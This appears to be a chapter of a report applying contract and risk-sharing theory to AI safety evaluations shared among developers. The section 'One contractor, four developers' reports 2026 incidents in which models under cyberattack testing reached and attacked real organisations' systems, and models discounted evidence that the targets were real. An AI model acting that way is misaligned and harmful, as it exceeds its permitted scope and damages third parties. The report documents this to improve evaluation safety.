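### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Studies of question answering suggest that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models using results from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 60 percent on HELM, at least about double the baseline rate. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 percent of the questions both got wrong,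 although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models made more similar errors, which is a problem for anyone who compares frontier models or uses them to check one another.

Some of the agreement between models comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can mislead models that otherwise have little in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to allow for this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It samples several answers from each model and compares them across pairs, counting how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. It then uses the other models' mistakes on each question to estimate how much agreement to expect. This helps identify unusually similar pairs, but a contract also has to allow for tempting questions,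 since they distort an average just as much as similar models do.

Voting among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. An evaluator that replaces one strong automated grader with a panel of weaker ones could therefore get less accurate grades.

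*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations that can be used directly in the variance formula. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left 414 questions, with a mean correlation of 0.78. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

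At a correlation of 0.77, the average of three results has a variance of 0.85, so three models are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. The best slope would be 0.54, compared with 0.68 at a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the human range.

Forecasting probably overstates how similar the models are, since an event that nobody expected makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o is also an old model now. None of these studies measures how often different models, or different tests, miss the same safety flaw. The 0.77 figure therefore gives a developer reason to take correlation seriously, but it isn't a reliable estimate of ρ for its contract.

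### One contractor, four developers

In 2026 a fault at one contractor affected tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The contractor, Irregular, runs simulated cyberattacks to find out what unreleased models can do. During some of these tests, models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations.

| Developer | Date of disclosure | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July and 9 September | Four incidents, the earliest in January |
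| OpenAI | 4 August | One incident |
| Meta | 5 August | One incident |
| Google | 18 September | Access to three companies' systems in May |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. OpenAI (2026) reported the same misconfiguration and said that the fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Meta also blamed Irregular's configuration. When Google confirmed its own case, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that it had been one of the last big developers without a disclosed security lapse.

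The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed that all four developers' cases were the same issue. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces that issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The coincidence of names appears in the accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but does not explain every incident. The unintended internet connection is a more likely common cause.

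Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, attributes the episode to poor supplier management rather than to four companies independently losing control of their models. Anthropic took a similar view in its first report but partly withdrew it in its September assessment, concluding that its models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

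Anthropic still believes that isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents. The shared environment therefore exposed every client to the same hazard, but the amount of harm depended partly on the model. In the variance formula, the errors had a large common part and a part specific to each developer.

Outsiders can't estimate the correlation, because they don't know how many tests went wrong. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined in August to say whether the fault had affected other clients. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* adds that the company's later account gave no total.

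Sharing a contractor also helped spread the warning. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different contractor with the same fault, the other three might have taken much longer to find it. But the public waited seven weeks for the fourth company's disclosure. A joint contract could set one disclosure deadline for all its members.

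The evaluator's care affects how likely a fault like this is, so the contract should not treat it as pure bad luck. Pay per flaw found gives an evaluator no reason to check that the network is closed, so the contract needs a separate penalty for containment failures. But the evaluator should not bear the whole loss, because Anthropic acknowledges that it could have checked the connection and monitored the tests more closely itself.

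### Sharing losses that arrive together

If A, B and C each face a loss with variance 1 and bear it alone, the total cost of the risk is 3.5. If they pool the losses and share them by risk tolerance, the cost falls to 0.86 for independent losses, 1.71 at a correlation of 0.5, and 2.57 at a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 1, the losses don't cancel at all, and pooling helps only because it moves risk from C, who is cautious, to A, who tolerates risk better.

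A developer's other exposures matter too. Suppose that for each unit lost through the shared evaluation, developer i's other business loses hᵢ on average. These outside losses add up to H for the group. If i also takes a share sᵢ of the shared loss, its exposure is sᵢ + hᵢ. Under Borch's rule, the group should divide its total exposure, 1 + H, in proportion to risk tolerance:

sᵢ + hᵢ = (τᵢ/T)·(1 + H),

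where τᵢ is developer i's risk tolerance and T is the group's. In the table, one developer's other business loses 0.5 for each unit of shared loss.

| | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside exposure | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| A is exposed | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| C is exposed | 0.86 | 0.43 | −0.29 |

C's negative share means A and B should pay C when the evaluation goes badly. This adjustment cuts the group's cost from 1.07 to 0.64. When A is the exposed developer, adjusting the shares lowers the cost only from 0.70 to 0.64, because A can tolerate more risk. Under CARA preferences, outside risks independent of the evaluation don't change the shares.

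OpenAI may have been in the exposed position when the Irregular incidents became public. Pardesi and Dey report that a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents about its models' earlier attack on Hugging Face. Another accident would probably do more damage to a company already under scrutiny, so there is a case for giving it a smaller share of the risk. But its partners could fairly object to subsidising the consequences of its past mistakes. A higher fixed payment from the exposed company would answer that objection.

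### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on the source of the correlation. The table applies the invented variances given earlier to three tests by one evaluator.

| Remedy | Variance still common to all three | Best slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Separate environments | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Varied methods | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Varied methods help most here only because the example assigns more variance to the method than to the environment. In the Irregular case, different scenarios would have limited the damage from the coincidence of names but left the internet connection open. Neither remedy changes how similar the models are.

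Separate environments must also be independently built or checked. In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in training and evaluation. They include using infrastructure once and then discarding it, limiting network access to an approved list, and bringing in independent auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Discarding an environment after each test keeps one test from contaminating the next, but if the evaluator builds every environment from the same faulty template, they will all have the same fault.

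Clients also need a way to trace a fault after the tests are over. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that an evaluator should be able to tell a client, months later, whether its tests ran on a configuration that turned out to be faulty. This requires a record of what the evaluator ran and how it set up the system. Developers in a joint contract could require one format for these records, so that B's and C's tests can be checked soon after A finds a fault.

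A second evaluator can provide a check and a backup, at extra cost. It makes the first evaluator's pay less risky only if it checks the same work, and it may fail at the same time as the first. In late July 2026, agents in the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber tests took unauthorised actions on the internet. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model. This time the internet access was deliberate, but the institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use it. In both cases, though, evaluators were running open-ended hacking exercises on models without their usual safeguards.

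AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around the start of October. Irregular had also paused the affected evaluations. A developer relying on one as a backup for the other could have had neither for a time. A better backup would use different methods as well as different staff and machines.

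Reserves can pay for losses that share a cause, though they don't prevent them. Suppose each of three developers has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 million because of an evaluation. The expected total loss is $300,000 a year, whether or not the risks are independent. If they are independent, a $10 million reserve is enough in all but about 3 years in 10,000. If all three losses have the same cause, that reserve falls short in 1 year in 100, and the group needs $30 million to be covered. A small evaluator might manage to compensate one client after an accident, but probably not all of them at once.

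The fund that holds the reserve could encourage precautions by charging less to members whose test environments pass an inspection. *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence* (Cohen, He and Liu, 2026) studies a similar discount offered by an insurer whose customers' precautions also affect one another's losses. The insurer observes a noisy measure of each customer's precautions in advance and lowers the premium when the measure is good. In the paper's numerical examples, offering two contracts instead of one raised the insurer's profit, but offering more than two added little, so the fund's price list could be short.

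Discounts can make an accident less likely, but the fund would still need enough money for all its members to claim at once. Adding more clients of the same evaluator would not help much, because their losses would happen together. An outside insurer can bear this risk more easily, since most of its other business is unrelated to AI testing.

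## When can the developers be treated as one agent?

In split testing, the developers do the work and an outside payer, such as a government or a common fund, rewards them for it. The payer could write a separate contract with each developer, or offer the group one contract and let A, B and C agree on how to divide the work and the pay. If the developers can watch one another work and make binding deals about it, the group responds to the single contract as one agent would. That agent's risk tolerance is the sum of the developers' tolerances, and its cost of testing is the sum of their costs.

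A payer won't always want the developers to cooperate like this. If the developers are identical, the payer gains from treating them as a team when the errors in their results have a correlation below one half. At higher correlations, the payer does better by rewarding each developer relative to the others, as long as they don't collude.

### What makes a group act as one agent

In the CARA model, the developers can be treated as one agent if they agree about the odds, can move money freely among themselves, can make binding side payments, and can observe and contract on one another's effort. To see what each condition does, suppose the payer promises the group a total W that depends on the measured results. Developer i has risk tolerance τᵢ and incurs cost cᵢ(eᵢ) for effort eᵢ. The group's total risk tolerance is T.

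When the developers agree about the odds, Borch's rule for sharing risk gives developer i a fraction τᵢ/T of W plus a fixed sum, for any given efforts. The group's cost of risk is then Var(W)/(2T). Developers who disagreed would also want to bet against one another, and their shares would no longer equal τᵢ/T.

Transferable money settles what the group tries to achieve. Fixed transfers cancel out of the sum of the certainty equivalents, so the developers can divide any gain in that sum in a way that makes all of them better off. They therefore choose their efforts to maximise

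E(W) − Σcᵢ(eᵢ) − Var(W)/(2T).

This is the certainty equivalent of a single agent with tolerance T and cost Σcᵢ(eᵢ). Bargaining power affects only the fixed sums.

Binding side payments are necessary because a developer that has just received a large payment would rather keep it than share it.

The developers can carry out their plan because they can see one another's effort. The plan requires C to work until its last unit of effort costs as much as it earns for the whole group, although C keeps only a seventh of those earnings. C will do this if A and B can check its work and withhold its money. If the developers could see only the results, as the payer does, they would still insure one another, but each would choose its effort in its own interest. Itoh (1991) explains in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* that side deals of that kind never benefit the payer.

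### Relative pay or team pay?

According to Itoh, Holmström and Milgrom (1990) proved in *Regulating trade among agents* that letting two agents cooperate is better for the payer than keeping them apart if and only if the correlation between the agents' results is below some cut-off. Itoh's restatement of the model doesn't give a number for the cut-off, but we can work it out for identical developers.

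Suppose A divides the testing with D, an invented developer with the same risk aversion r, cost c and noise variance σ². Each tests one area, and its measured result is its effort plus noise. The two noise terms have correlation ρ. The payer is risk-neutral and values each unit of effort at 1, and the developers care only about their pay and costs.

If A and D don't cooperate, the payer can use D's result to remove some of the luck from A's pay. A earns a fixed sum plus β for each unit of its own result, minus γ for each unit of D's. The deduction doesn't change A's effort, which is still β/c, because A can't affect D's result. The variance of A's pay is σ²·(β² + γ² − 2ρβγ). This is smallest when γ = ρβ, which leaves β²σ²·(1 − ρ²). The one-payer benchmark then gives

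β = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²·(1 − ρ²)).

Economists call this relative performance pay. If the results are perfectly correlated, the comparison removes all the luck, so the payer can set β at 1 without exposing anyone to risk.

If A and D do cooperate, their total tolerance is 2/r. Suppose the payer gives the pair v for each unit of either result. Each developer's effort is v/c, and the variance of the total payment is 2v²σ²·(1 + ρ). The joint surplus is

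2v/c − v²/c − r·v²σ²·(1 + ρ)/2,

which is largest when

v = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²·(1 + ρ)/2).

Under either scheme, the combined surplus from the two developers is the best slope divided by c, so the payer should choose the scheme with the higher slope. Since 1 − ρ² = (1 + ρ)(1 − ρ), team pay is better when 1/2 < 1 − ρ, or ρ < 1/2. The table sets r·c·σ² to 1.

| Correlation | Slope with relative pay | Slope with team pay |
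|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The team's advantage is easiest to see when the results are uncorrelated. Under separate contracts, A and D each have a slope of 0.5 on their own result, and each bears a risk premium of 0.125. If they cooperate, each can take a slope of 0.25 on both results. The pair still earns 0.5 from each unit of effort, so both developers work as hard as before, but the luck in the two results partly cancels and the premium falls to 0.0625 each. Because the premium is lower, the payer can raise the pair's combined slope to 0.67.

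Correlation weakens this advantage and makes comparisons between developers more informative. The cut-off is one half for any number of identical developers, whatever their risk aversion, costs and noise.

The correlation between developers' safety tests is unknown. It may be fairly low when one developer tests for help with cyberattacks and another for deception, and higher when both run the same test suite on their own models.

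The correlation may also depend on effort, if results move together only when both developers search carefully enough to find the flaws their models share. Fleckinger's *Correlation and relative performance evaluation* shows that in such cases, higher correlation doesn't necessarily call for more competition, and the best contract generally mixes relative and joint rewards.

### Help, sabotage and collusion

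Under relative pay, at a correlation of 0.8, A's pay falls by 0.59 for every unit by which D's result improves. If A discovers a better way to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model, it therefore has a reason to keep the method to itself, and even to pass on a faulty tool. Under team pay, A earns more when D does well.

Help between developers can greatly increase the surplus. Suppose A and D are equally good at testing in both areas, and a developer's cost of working in one area doesn't depend on how much it does in the other, perhaps because different staff do the work. At a correlation of 0.8, team pay then yields a surplus of 1.38, compared with 0.74 for relative pay without any help. Much of the gain comes from the assumption about costs. Each further unit of work in an area costs more than the last, so the two developers spend less in total if they split both jobs equally than if each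 does one job alone.

With costs like these, Itoh proves that a payer should sometimes make both developers responsible for both areas even if they make no side deals. This result requires uncorrelated errors and diminishing returns to effort. In his linear model, rewarding each developer for both results is best however correlated the errors are, if the payer can't prevent sabotage and the two areas are about equally costly to test and equally hard to measure.

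The case for help is weaker when it takes effort away from a developer's own tests. In an example from the lecture notes *Moral Hazard*, helping makes a developer's own work harder. The payer then has to change the pay scheme substantially to get any help at all, so a small amount of help leaves the payer worse off. Developers with few specialists may well be in this position.

Relative pay also gives developers a reason to collude. When A and D combine their contracts, the deductions cancel most of the rewards, and the pair earns only β·(1 − ρ) per unit of effort. At a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.15 instead of 0.74. If they secretly agree to act as a team, each cuts its effort from 0.74 to 0.15, and the joint surplus falls from 0.74 to 0.25. The payer set the fixed sums expecting hard work, so it loses 0.27 (assuming the developers' outside options are worth nothing). A contract designed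 for a team would have given the payer a surplus of 0.53.

Some evidence suggests that workers behave this way. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, cite a study of a fruit farm where average productivity rose when the owners stopped basing workers' pay on their performance relative to one another. Collusion should be easier for a handful of AI developers whose safety staff already talk to one another, so relative pay looks risky for them even when the correlation is high.

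A payer could ask each developer to report on the other's effort instead of letting them cooperate. If they reported honestly, the payer could get full effort without exposing either to risk, which is better than team pay. But developers who can make side deals can also agree on what to report. Itoh adds that effort is often hard to define in a formal contract, while people who work closely together can reach an informal understanding about it.

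### When developers can't pay the money back

The CARA model allows negative payments, where a developer owes the payer money, and a small developer might be unable to pay. Fleckinger and colleagues instead model two risk-neutral agents who never owe the payer money and whose projects each succeed or fail. Suppose effort costs a developer 1 and raises its chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5. If the payer rewards each developer separately, it has to promise 4 for a success to induce effort, at an expected cost of 2 per developer.

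When side deals are binding and results are independent, the payer can do better by paying the pair about 10.7 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost falls to 1.33 per developer for the same effort. Two successes are the strongest evidence that both developers worked, so the payer gets the most for its money by rewarding only that outcome. The advantage of team pay therefore doesn't depend on risk aversion.

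Relative pay works poorly here if the developers can collude. The payer would normally offer 8 to a developer that succeeds while the other fails. With that prize, both developers would be better off agreeing to make no effort, because they would avoid the work and still have a good chance of producing one winner. To prevent this, the payer has to double the prize to 16.

In this model, developers who expect to keep working together can also motivate each other without enforceable side payments, because each can threaten to stop making an effort if the other stops. In a one-off project, each developer must receive 8 under team pay when both succeed. If the project repeats indefinitely and the developers value next period's money at 90 percent of this period's, 5.5 is enough, which is close to the 5.3 each would need under a binding deal.

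In this repeated setting, relative pay becomes better at a much lower correlation, about 0.18 when both developers work and don't collude. The threshold of one half is therefore specific to the CARA model with binding deals, and payers can't rely on it as a general rule.

### Developers with different risk attitudes

Return to A, B and C, whose risk tolerances are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and suppose each tests one area with the same cost c and noise variance σ². Every pair of results has correlation ρ. If they cooperate, their total tolerance T is 1.75, and the best team slope on each result is

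v = 1/(1 + c·σ²·(1 + 2ρ)/T).

Without cooperation, the payer compares each developer's result with the other two. This leaves a fraction (1 − ρ)(1 + 2ρ)/(1 + ρ) of the variance, and each developer gets a different slope because each minds that risk to a different degree. With c and σ² equal to 1, the results are:

| Correlation | Relative slopes for A, B and C | Surplus with relative pay | Team slope | Surplus with team pay |
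|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.78, 0.63, 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Team pay is now better up to a correlation of about 0.55. If costs and noise are the same for everyone, differences in risk tolerance always raise the cut-off above one half, because a team can separate who does the work from who bears the risk. With uncorrelated results, relative pay gets only 0.20 units of effort from C, because C is too cautious to accept a steeper slope. In the team, C makes the same effort as A, 0.64 units, but bears only a seventh of the risk. For each extra unit of C's result, A receives 0.36, B receives 0.18 and C receives 0.09. C therefore has little direct financial reason to work hard, and the arrangement depends heavily on A and B being able to check C's work.

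Differences between developers can also make a team less attractive to the payer. When two developers work in the same area, a team divides the work to minimise their combined cost. A payer dealing with them separately might prefer to give more work to the developer that tolerates risk better. Itoh's proof that cooperation benefits the payer in this setting therefore covers only developers with similar enough costs and risk attitudes. It doesn't show that cooperation harms the payer when they differ.

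### One agent with many tasks

Once the developers act as one agent, a payer can use the theory of a single agent with several tasks, which Holmstrom and Milgrom developed in their 1991 paper. Each developer's area becomes one of the agent's tasks. If task k has cost cₖ and result xₖ, its best slope is

vₖ = 1 − cₖ·Cov(W, xₖ)/T.

The covariance measures how much a result adds to the risk in the group's total pay. The payer should set a lower slope on a result if it is noisy or its errors are positively correlated with the others'. If C's test has a noise variance of 4, A's and B's tests each have a variance of 1, and the errors are uncorrelated, the slopes are 0.64 for A's and B's results and 0.30 for C's. As with the builder, a strong bonus for measurable work can draw the whole team away from work that can't be measured.

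Itoh showed that the gain from cooperation doesn't depend on the simplifying assumptions of the linear model. His *Coalitions, Incentives, and Risk Sharing* (circulated in 1990, published in 1993) uses a much more general model of effort and pay. It proves that side deals benefit the payer when the agents observe each other's effort perfectly and their errors are independent, even if neither agent can affect the other's results. The convenient formulas with one fixed risk tolerance for the group, however, depend on CARA preferences.

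Barlo and Ozdogan (2011), in *Optimality of linearity with collusion and renegotiation*, extend the single-agent treatment to continuous time. Any number of CARA agents work on one project and can revise their deals at every moment. They control both the average result and its variability, just as a testing team can choose between routine checks and long shots. Barlo and Ozdogan prove that the payer, who sees only the final result, can still use a contract linear in that result, and that the agents have no reason to renegotiate it. Each agent's share of the risk is again τᵢ/T. The proof requires that the agents see everything the others do, which is a demanding assumption for rival companies.

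Continuous-time models of agents who don't cooperate require more complicated contracts. In *Contracting a Crowd of Heterogeneous Agents* (Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and Ekren, 2026), each agent's effort affects the others' results to a different degree. The payer makes pay depend more strongly on results for the agents whose work helps the others most, so it has to know who influences whom. A cooperating team would take these effects into account on its own.

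*Contracting theory with competitive interacting Agents* (Elie and Possamaï, 2016) studies agents who enjoy outperforming one another. The best contract bases each agent's pay on every project. If one agent is much more competitive than the other, the payer may want both agents to work on the more competitive agent's project and undermine the other's. This would be perverse in safety testing, because the payer needs reliable results from every area.

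### What the payer no longer has to do

A payer facing a cooperating group can negotiate once and offer one fixed sum. That sum has to make the contract worth at least as much to the group as its members' combined outside options. If the areas are equally costly to test and equally noisy, with the same correlation between every pair, the payer doesn't need separate figures for A, B and C. It can pay a single rate on their combined result, which is 0.64 per unit when the errors are uncorrelated.

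The payer also doesn't have to decide how much each developer gets. If it prescribed equal shares, A, B and C would trade with each other until their shares were again based on risk tolerance. *The Optimality of Team Contracts* (2013) compares contracts that a payer designs centrally to withstand side deals with contracts that leave such decisions to a two-member team. In the simple case here, the payer gains nothing from central control, because the developers' efforts depend only on the total slope for each result. As Barlo and Ozdogan point out, the payer doesn't need to know who has the strongest bargaining position, only that the group will reach an efficient deal.

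The payer does need to estimate the group's total risk tolerance, though a rough estimate may be good enough. If it thought A, B and C had a total tolerance of 3 instead of 1.75, it would set the slope at 0.75 and lose about 3 percent of the surplus.

The developers would still have to agree on their shares, decide what counts as adequate testing, and give one another enough access to check it. No arrangement that AI developers have disclosed goes this far. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but a team contract would also require each to check how carefully the other had tested.

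## What breaks the treatment as one agent?

The case for treating A, B and C as one agent rests on the assumptions that they agree about the odds, keep the same risk tolerance as their wealth changes, can check one another's work, and can pay what they owe. Real developers will violate most of these assumptions, though not every violation stops them from acting as one agent. Contract terms can limit the harm from differing beliefs and risk attitudes. Fixing hidden effort usually takes an outside party, and dealing with losses larger than a developer's assets probably takes new law.

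### Risk tolerance that changes with wealth

Under CARA, a developer's risk tolerance doesn't change with its wealth, but most companies' risk tolerance probably rises as they get richer. Suppose A has logarithmic utility, so its tolerance equals its wealth, while C's tolerance stays at $1 billion. The group's tolerance is still the sum of its members' tolerances, but that sum now depends on how wealth is divided among the members.

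A and C own $10 billion between them. They are considering a joint project with an average net benefit of $5 million and a standard deviation of $200 million.

| A's wealth | C's wealth | Group's risk tolerance | Cost of the risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $2 million | Accept |
| $1 billion | $9 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | Reject |

Bargaining can also change the decision. If C negotiates a large fixed payment from A, wealth moves to C and the whole group becomes more cautious. Under CARA, fixed payments between members had no such effect.

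In *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989) work out which groups avoid this problem when the members agree about the odds. Each member's risk tolerance has to be a linear function of its wealth, with the same slope for every member. CARA is the case where the slope is zero. Two developers with logarithmic utility also qualify, because both slopes are 1 and the group's tolerance equals its total wealth however they divide it. But they generally stop qualifying if their other income is uncertain and stays outside the agreement, while CARA developers still qualify in that case.

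Any other group will make some choices that look irrational. From almost any starting position, there are pairs of gambles that the group would reject separately, but it would accept a coin toss between them. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare this to a couple choosing between tennis in the Bahamas and shopping in Paris. Each would rather stay at home than take the other's holiday, but both might accept a coin toss.

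*Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules* (Hara and Kuzmics, 2002) considers groups whose members don't become more averse to gambling a given fraction of their wealth as they get richer. If the members' risk tolerances rise with wealth at different rates, the group becomes less averse to such gambles as its total wealth grows. Contract terms that suited a group of developers in a good year may therefore no longer suit it after losses.

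A contract can mostly repair this failure by fixing the members' shares before they choose among projects and by covering only modest risks. A $10 million overrun barely changes either developer's risk tolerance. A failed launch that cost A half of its $9 billion would cut the group's tolerance from $10 billion to $5.5 billion. A contract that covers such losses should specify how its terms will change afterwards.

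### Different beliefs about the odds

CARA developers can act as one agent even if they disagree about the odds. In this example, A and D, the equally tolerant pair from the comparison of relative and team pay, each have a tolerance of 1. A puts the chance that a shared evaluation will fail at 1 percent, and D puts it at 10 percent.

Borch's rule now has to include each developer's probability pᵢ(s) for each outcome s. Going through the same steps as before, with a logarithm of pᵢ(s) added, gives developer i

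yᵢ = (τᵢ/T)·x + tᵢ + τᵢ·ln(pᵢ(s)/q(s)).

Here q(s) is the probability the group acts on, and it is proportional to the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, weighted by their risk tolerances. *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games* (Anthropelos and Kardaras, 2014) gives a general version of this standard result. For A and D, the geometric mean is √(0.01 × 0.10) = 0.0316 for failure and √(0.99 × 0.90) = 0.944 for success. Dividing the first by their sum gives a 3.2 percent chance of failure.

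A more tolerant member's opinion counts for more. If A still said 1 percent but its partner was C, with a tolerance of 0.25 and a belief of 10 percent, the pair would act on 1.6 percent. If A and C swapped beliefs, the pair would act on 6.4 percent.

The last term in the formula is a side bet, a payment between members that depends on something they disagree about. At the market terms that Anthropelos and Kardaras derive, A pays D 1.16 if the evaluation fails, and D pays A 0.039 if it succeeds. Each considers the bet worthwhile, as A's certainty equivalent rises by 0.016 and D's by 0.034.

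Pratt and Zeckhauser show that the best side bets for a CARA group don't depend on which project it chooses. A and D can therefore agree on their bets first, then choose projects as one agent with a belief of 3.2 percent. They should agree on the bets before any results come in, because there may be less to bet on afterwards.

But the bet would pay D 1.16 if the evaluation failed. If D does some of the testing, that payment gives it a reason to test badly. Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that members can't influence the outcome by their own efforts, so their argument doesn't cover this case. Developers could safely bet on events outside their control, such as a new legal requirement, but betting on the quality of their own testing would be a mistake.

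The bets also need a limit. *Risk sharing with Lambda Value-at-Risk under heterogeneous beliefs* (Liu, Tsanakas and Wei, 2024) considers two parties who are each certain of something the other thinks impossible. Under many common measures of risk, both can keep improving their positions, as they see them, by betting more, so no best agreement exists. In practice, the loser would eventually be unable to pay.

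### When the group has no belief of its own

If a group's members don't have CARA utility, the probability the group acts on can depend on their bargaining power. If A and D had logarithmic utility, for example, the group's probability would be a weighted arithmetic average of theirs. The weights would be the kᵢ in Borch's rule, which reflect how favourably the agreement treats each member.

| Weights on A and D | Chance of failure, CARA pair | Chance of failure, logarithmic pair |
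|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 3.2% | 9.1% |

For any one set of weights, the logarithmic pair still acts like a single decision-maker, and A and D share the total in fixed proportions within each outcome. Amershi and Stoeckenius prove that such linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary for a group with differing beliefs to act as one. However, a new bargain produces a different decision-maker. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that when members disagree about the odds, only groups made up entirely of CARA members avoid this change.

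An outside payer negotiating with A and D therefore can't find out what the group believes until the two have settled their shares. The solution is again to fix the shares first. The group then has a definite belief, but that belief depends as much on the negotiation as on the evidence.

Side bets also don't help with decisions whose results everyone shares, such as which evaluator to hire. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) requires a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences and not to rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does. A group that meets both conditions can respect all its members' preferences only if they share the same belief about the odds.

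Even a unanimous vote can be misleading. Suppose a test that is sure to catch a particular flaw would cost A and D 1 each. The flaw would cost A 80 and D 8. A puts the chance of the flaw at 1 percent and D puts it at 10 percent, so each expects to lose 0.8 without the test. That is less than the 1 each would pay, so both vote against it. But the flaw would cost them 88 in total, so the test would be worth its total price of 2 if the chance of the flaw were above about 2.3 percent. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a duel from earlier work in which differences in beliefs and tastes similarly cancel out and produce a false consensus.

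A contract could require the developers to exchange evidence and agree on a probability before they vote. They could also get the probability from an internal market. In *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013), traders buy and sell securities that pay out on uncertain events, and the prices represent the group's belief. Under suitable assumptions, the group's total demand for a security equals that of one "super-agent" whose belief equals the price. The result requires traders to take prices as given, and three developers probably wouldn't.

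### Why members misreport

The formula for A and D's side bet treats their stated beliefs as their true beliefs. Anthropelos and Kardaras study what happens when the members of a small group all accept the efficient formula but report strategically. In their model, each member's report combines its beliefs with the risks it already carries, so the results apply to misstated risks as well as misstated odds.

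Each member understates the chance of outcomes in which it would receive a payment under the agreement, and overstates the chance of outcomes in which it would have to make one. This lowers the price of the cover it buys and raises the price of the cover it sells. Applying their equilibrium conditions to A and D gives the following.

| | Both honest | Both strategic |
|---|---|---|
| A's stated chance of failure | 1% | 2.2% |
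| D's stated chance of failure | 10% | 6.6% |
| A pays D after a failure | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| D pays A after a success | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Combined gain | 0.050 | 0.037 |

The bet shrinks by about half, and the pair loses a quarter of its gain. Neither member would gain by being honest alone, although both would do better if both were honest. The loss grows with the disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, two members with a tolerance of 1 have opposite views about an uncertain quantity. As their views move further apart, the efficient bet keeps gaining value, but the strategic bet is never worth more than 1 to either member.

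Misreporting also limits insurance. In a two-member agreement, neither member ever receives more than its own risk tolerance, so the least risk-tolerant members get the least protection even though they need it most. C, with a tolerance of 0.25, would never get more than 0.25 from A, however large C's loss was.

Anthropelos and Kardaras show that a very risk-tolerant member does better when everyone is strategic than when everyone is honest, because it gets a higher price for taking on others' risks. A developer with huge reserves may therefore prefer private bargaining to rules that encourage honesty.

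Members have a reason to misreport their beliefs even if they all want the same thing. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) models individuals who all want society to be richer but disagree about the odds, and whose reported beliefs determine a joint portfolio. If A and D averaged their reports and A truthfully reported 1 percent, D could raise the average to its own estimate of 10 percent by reporting 19 percent.

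A fund's administrator could check some of what members report, such as insurance policies, debts and launch dates, but not their beliefs. Anthropelos and Kardaras argue that a member can hardly reject the process by claiming that another's stated belief is false. The contract could instead take its probabilities from outside forecasters. Members would then have no reason to misreport the odds, but they might not want to share risks based on probabilities they don't believe.

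### Hidden effort inside the group

A team contract depends on the developers being able to check one another's work. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studies what happens when they can't. Suppose that A, B and C test together and share the benefits, with no outside payer. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the group, developer i's effort costs it eᵢ²/2, and for now nobody minds risk. The group's surplus is

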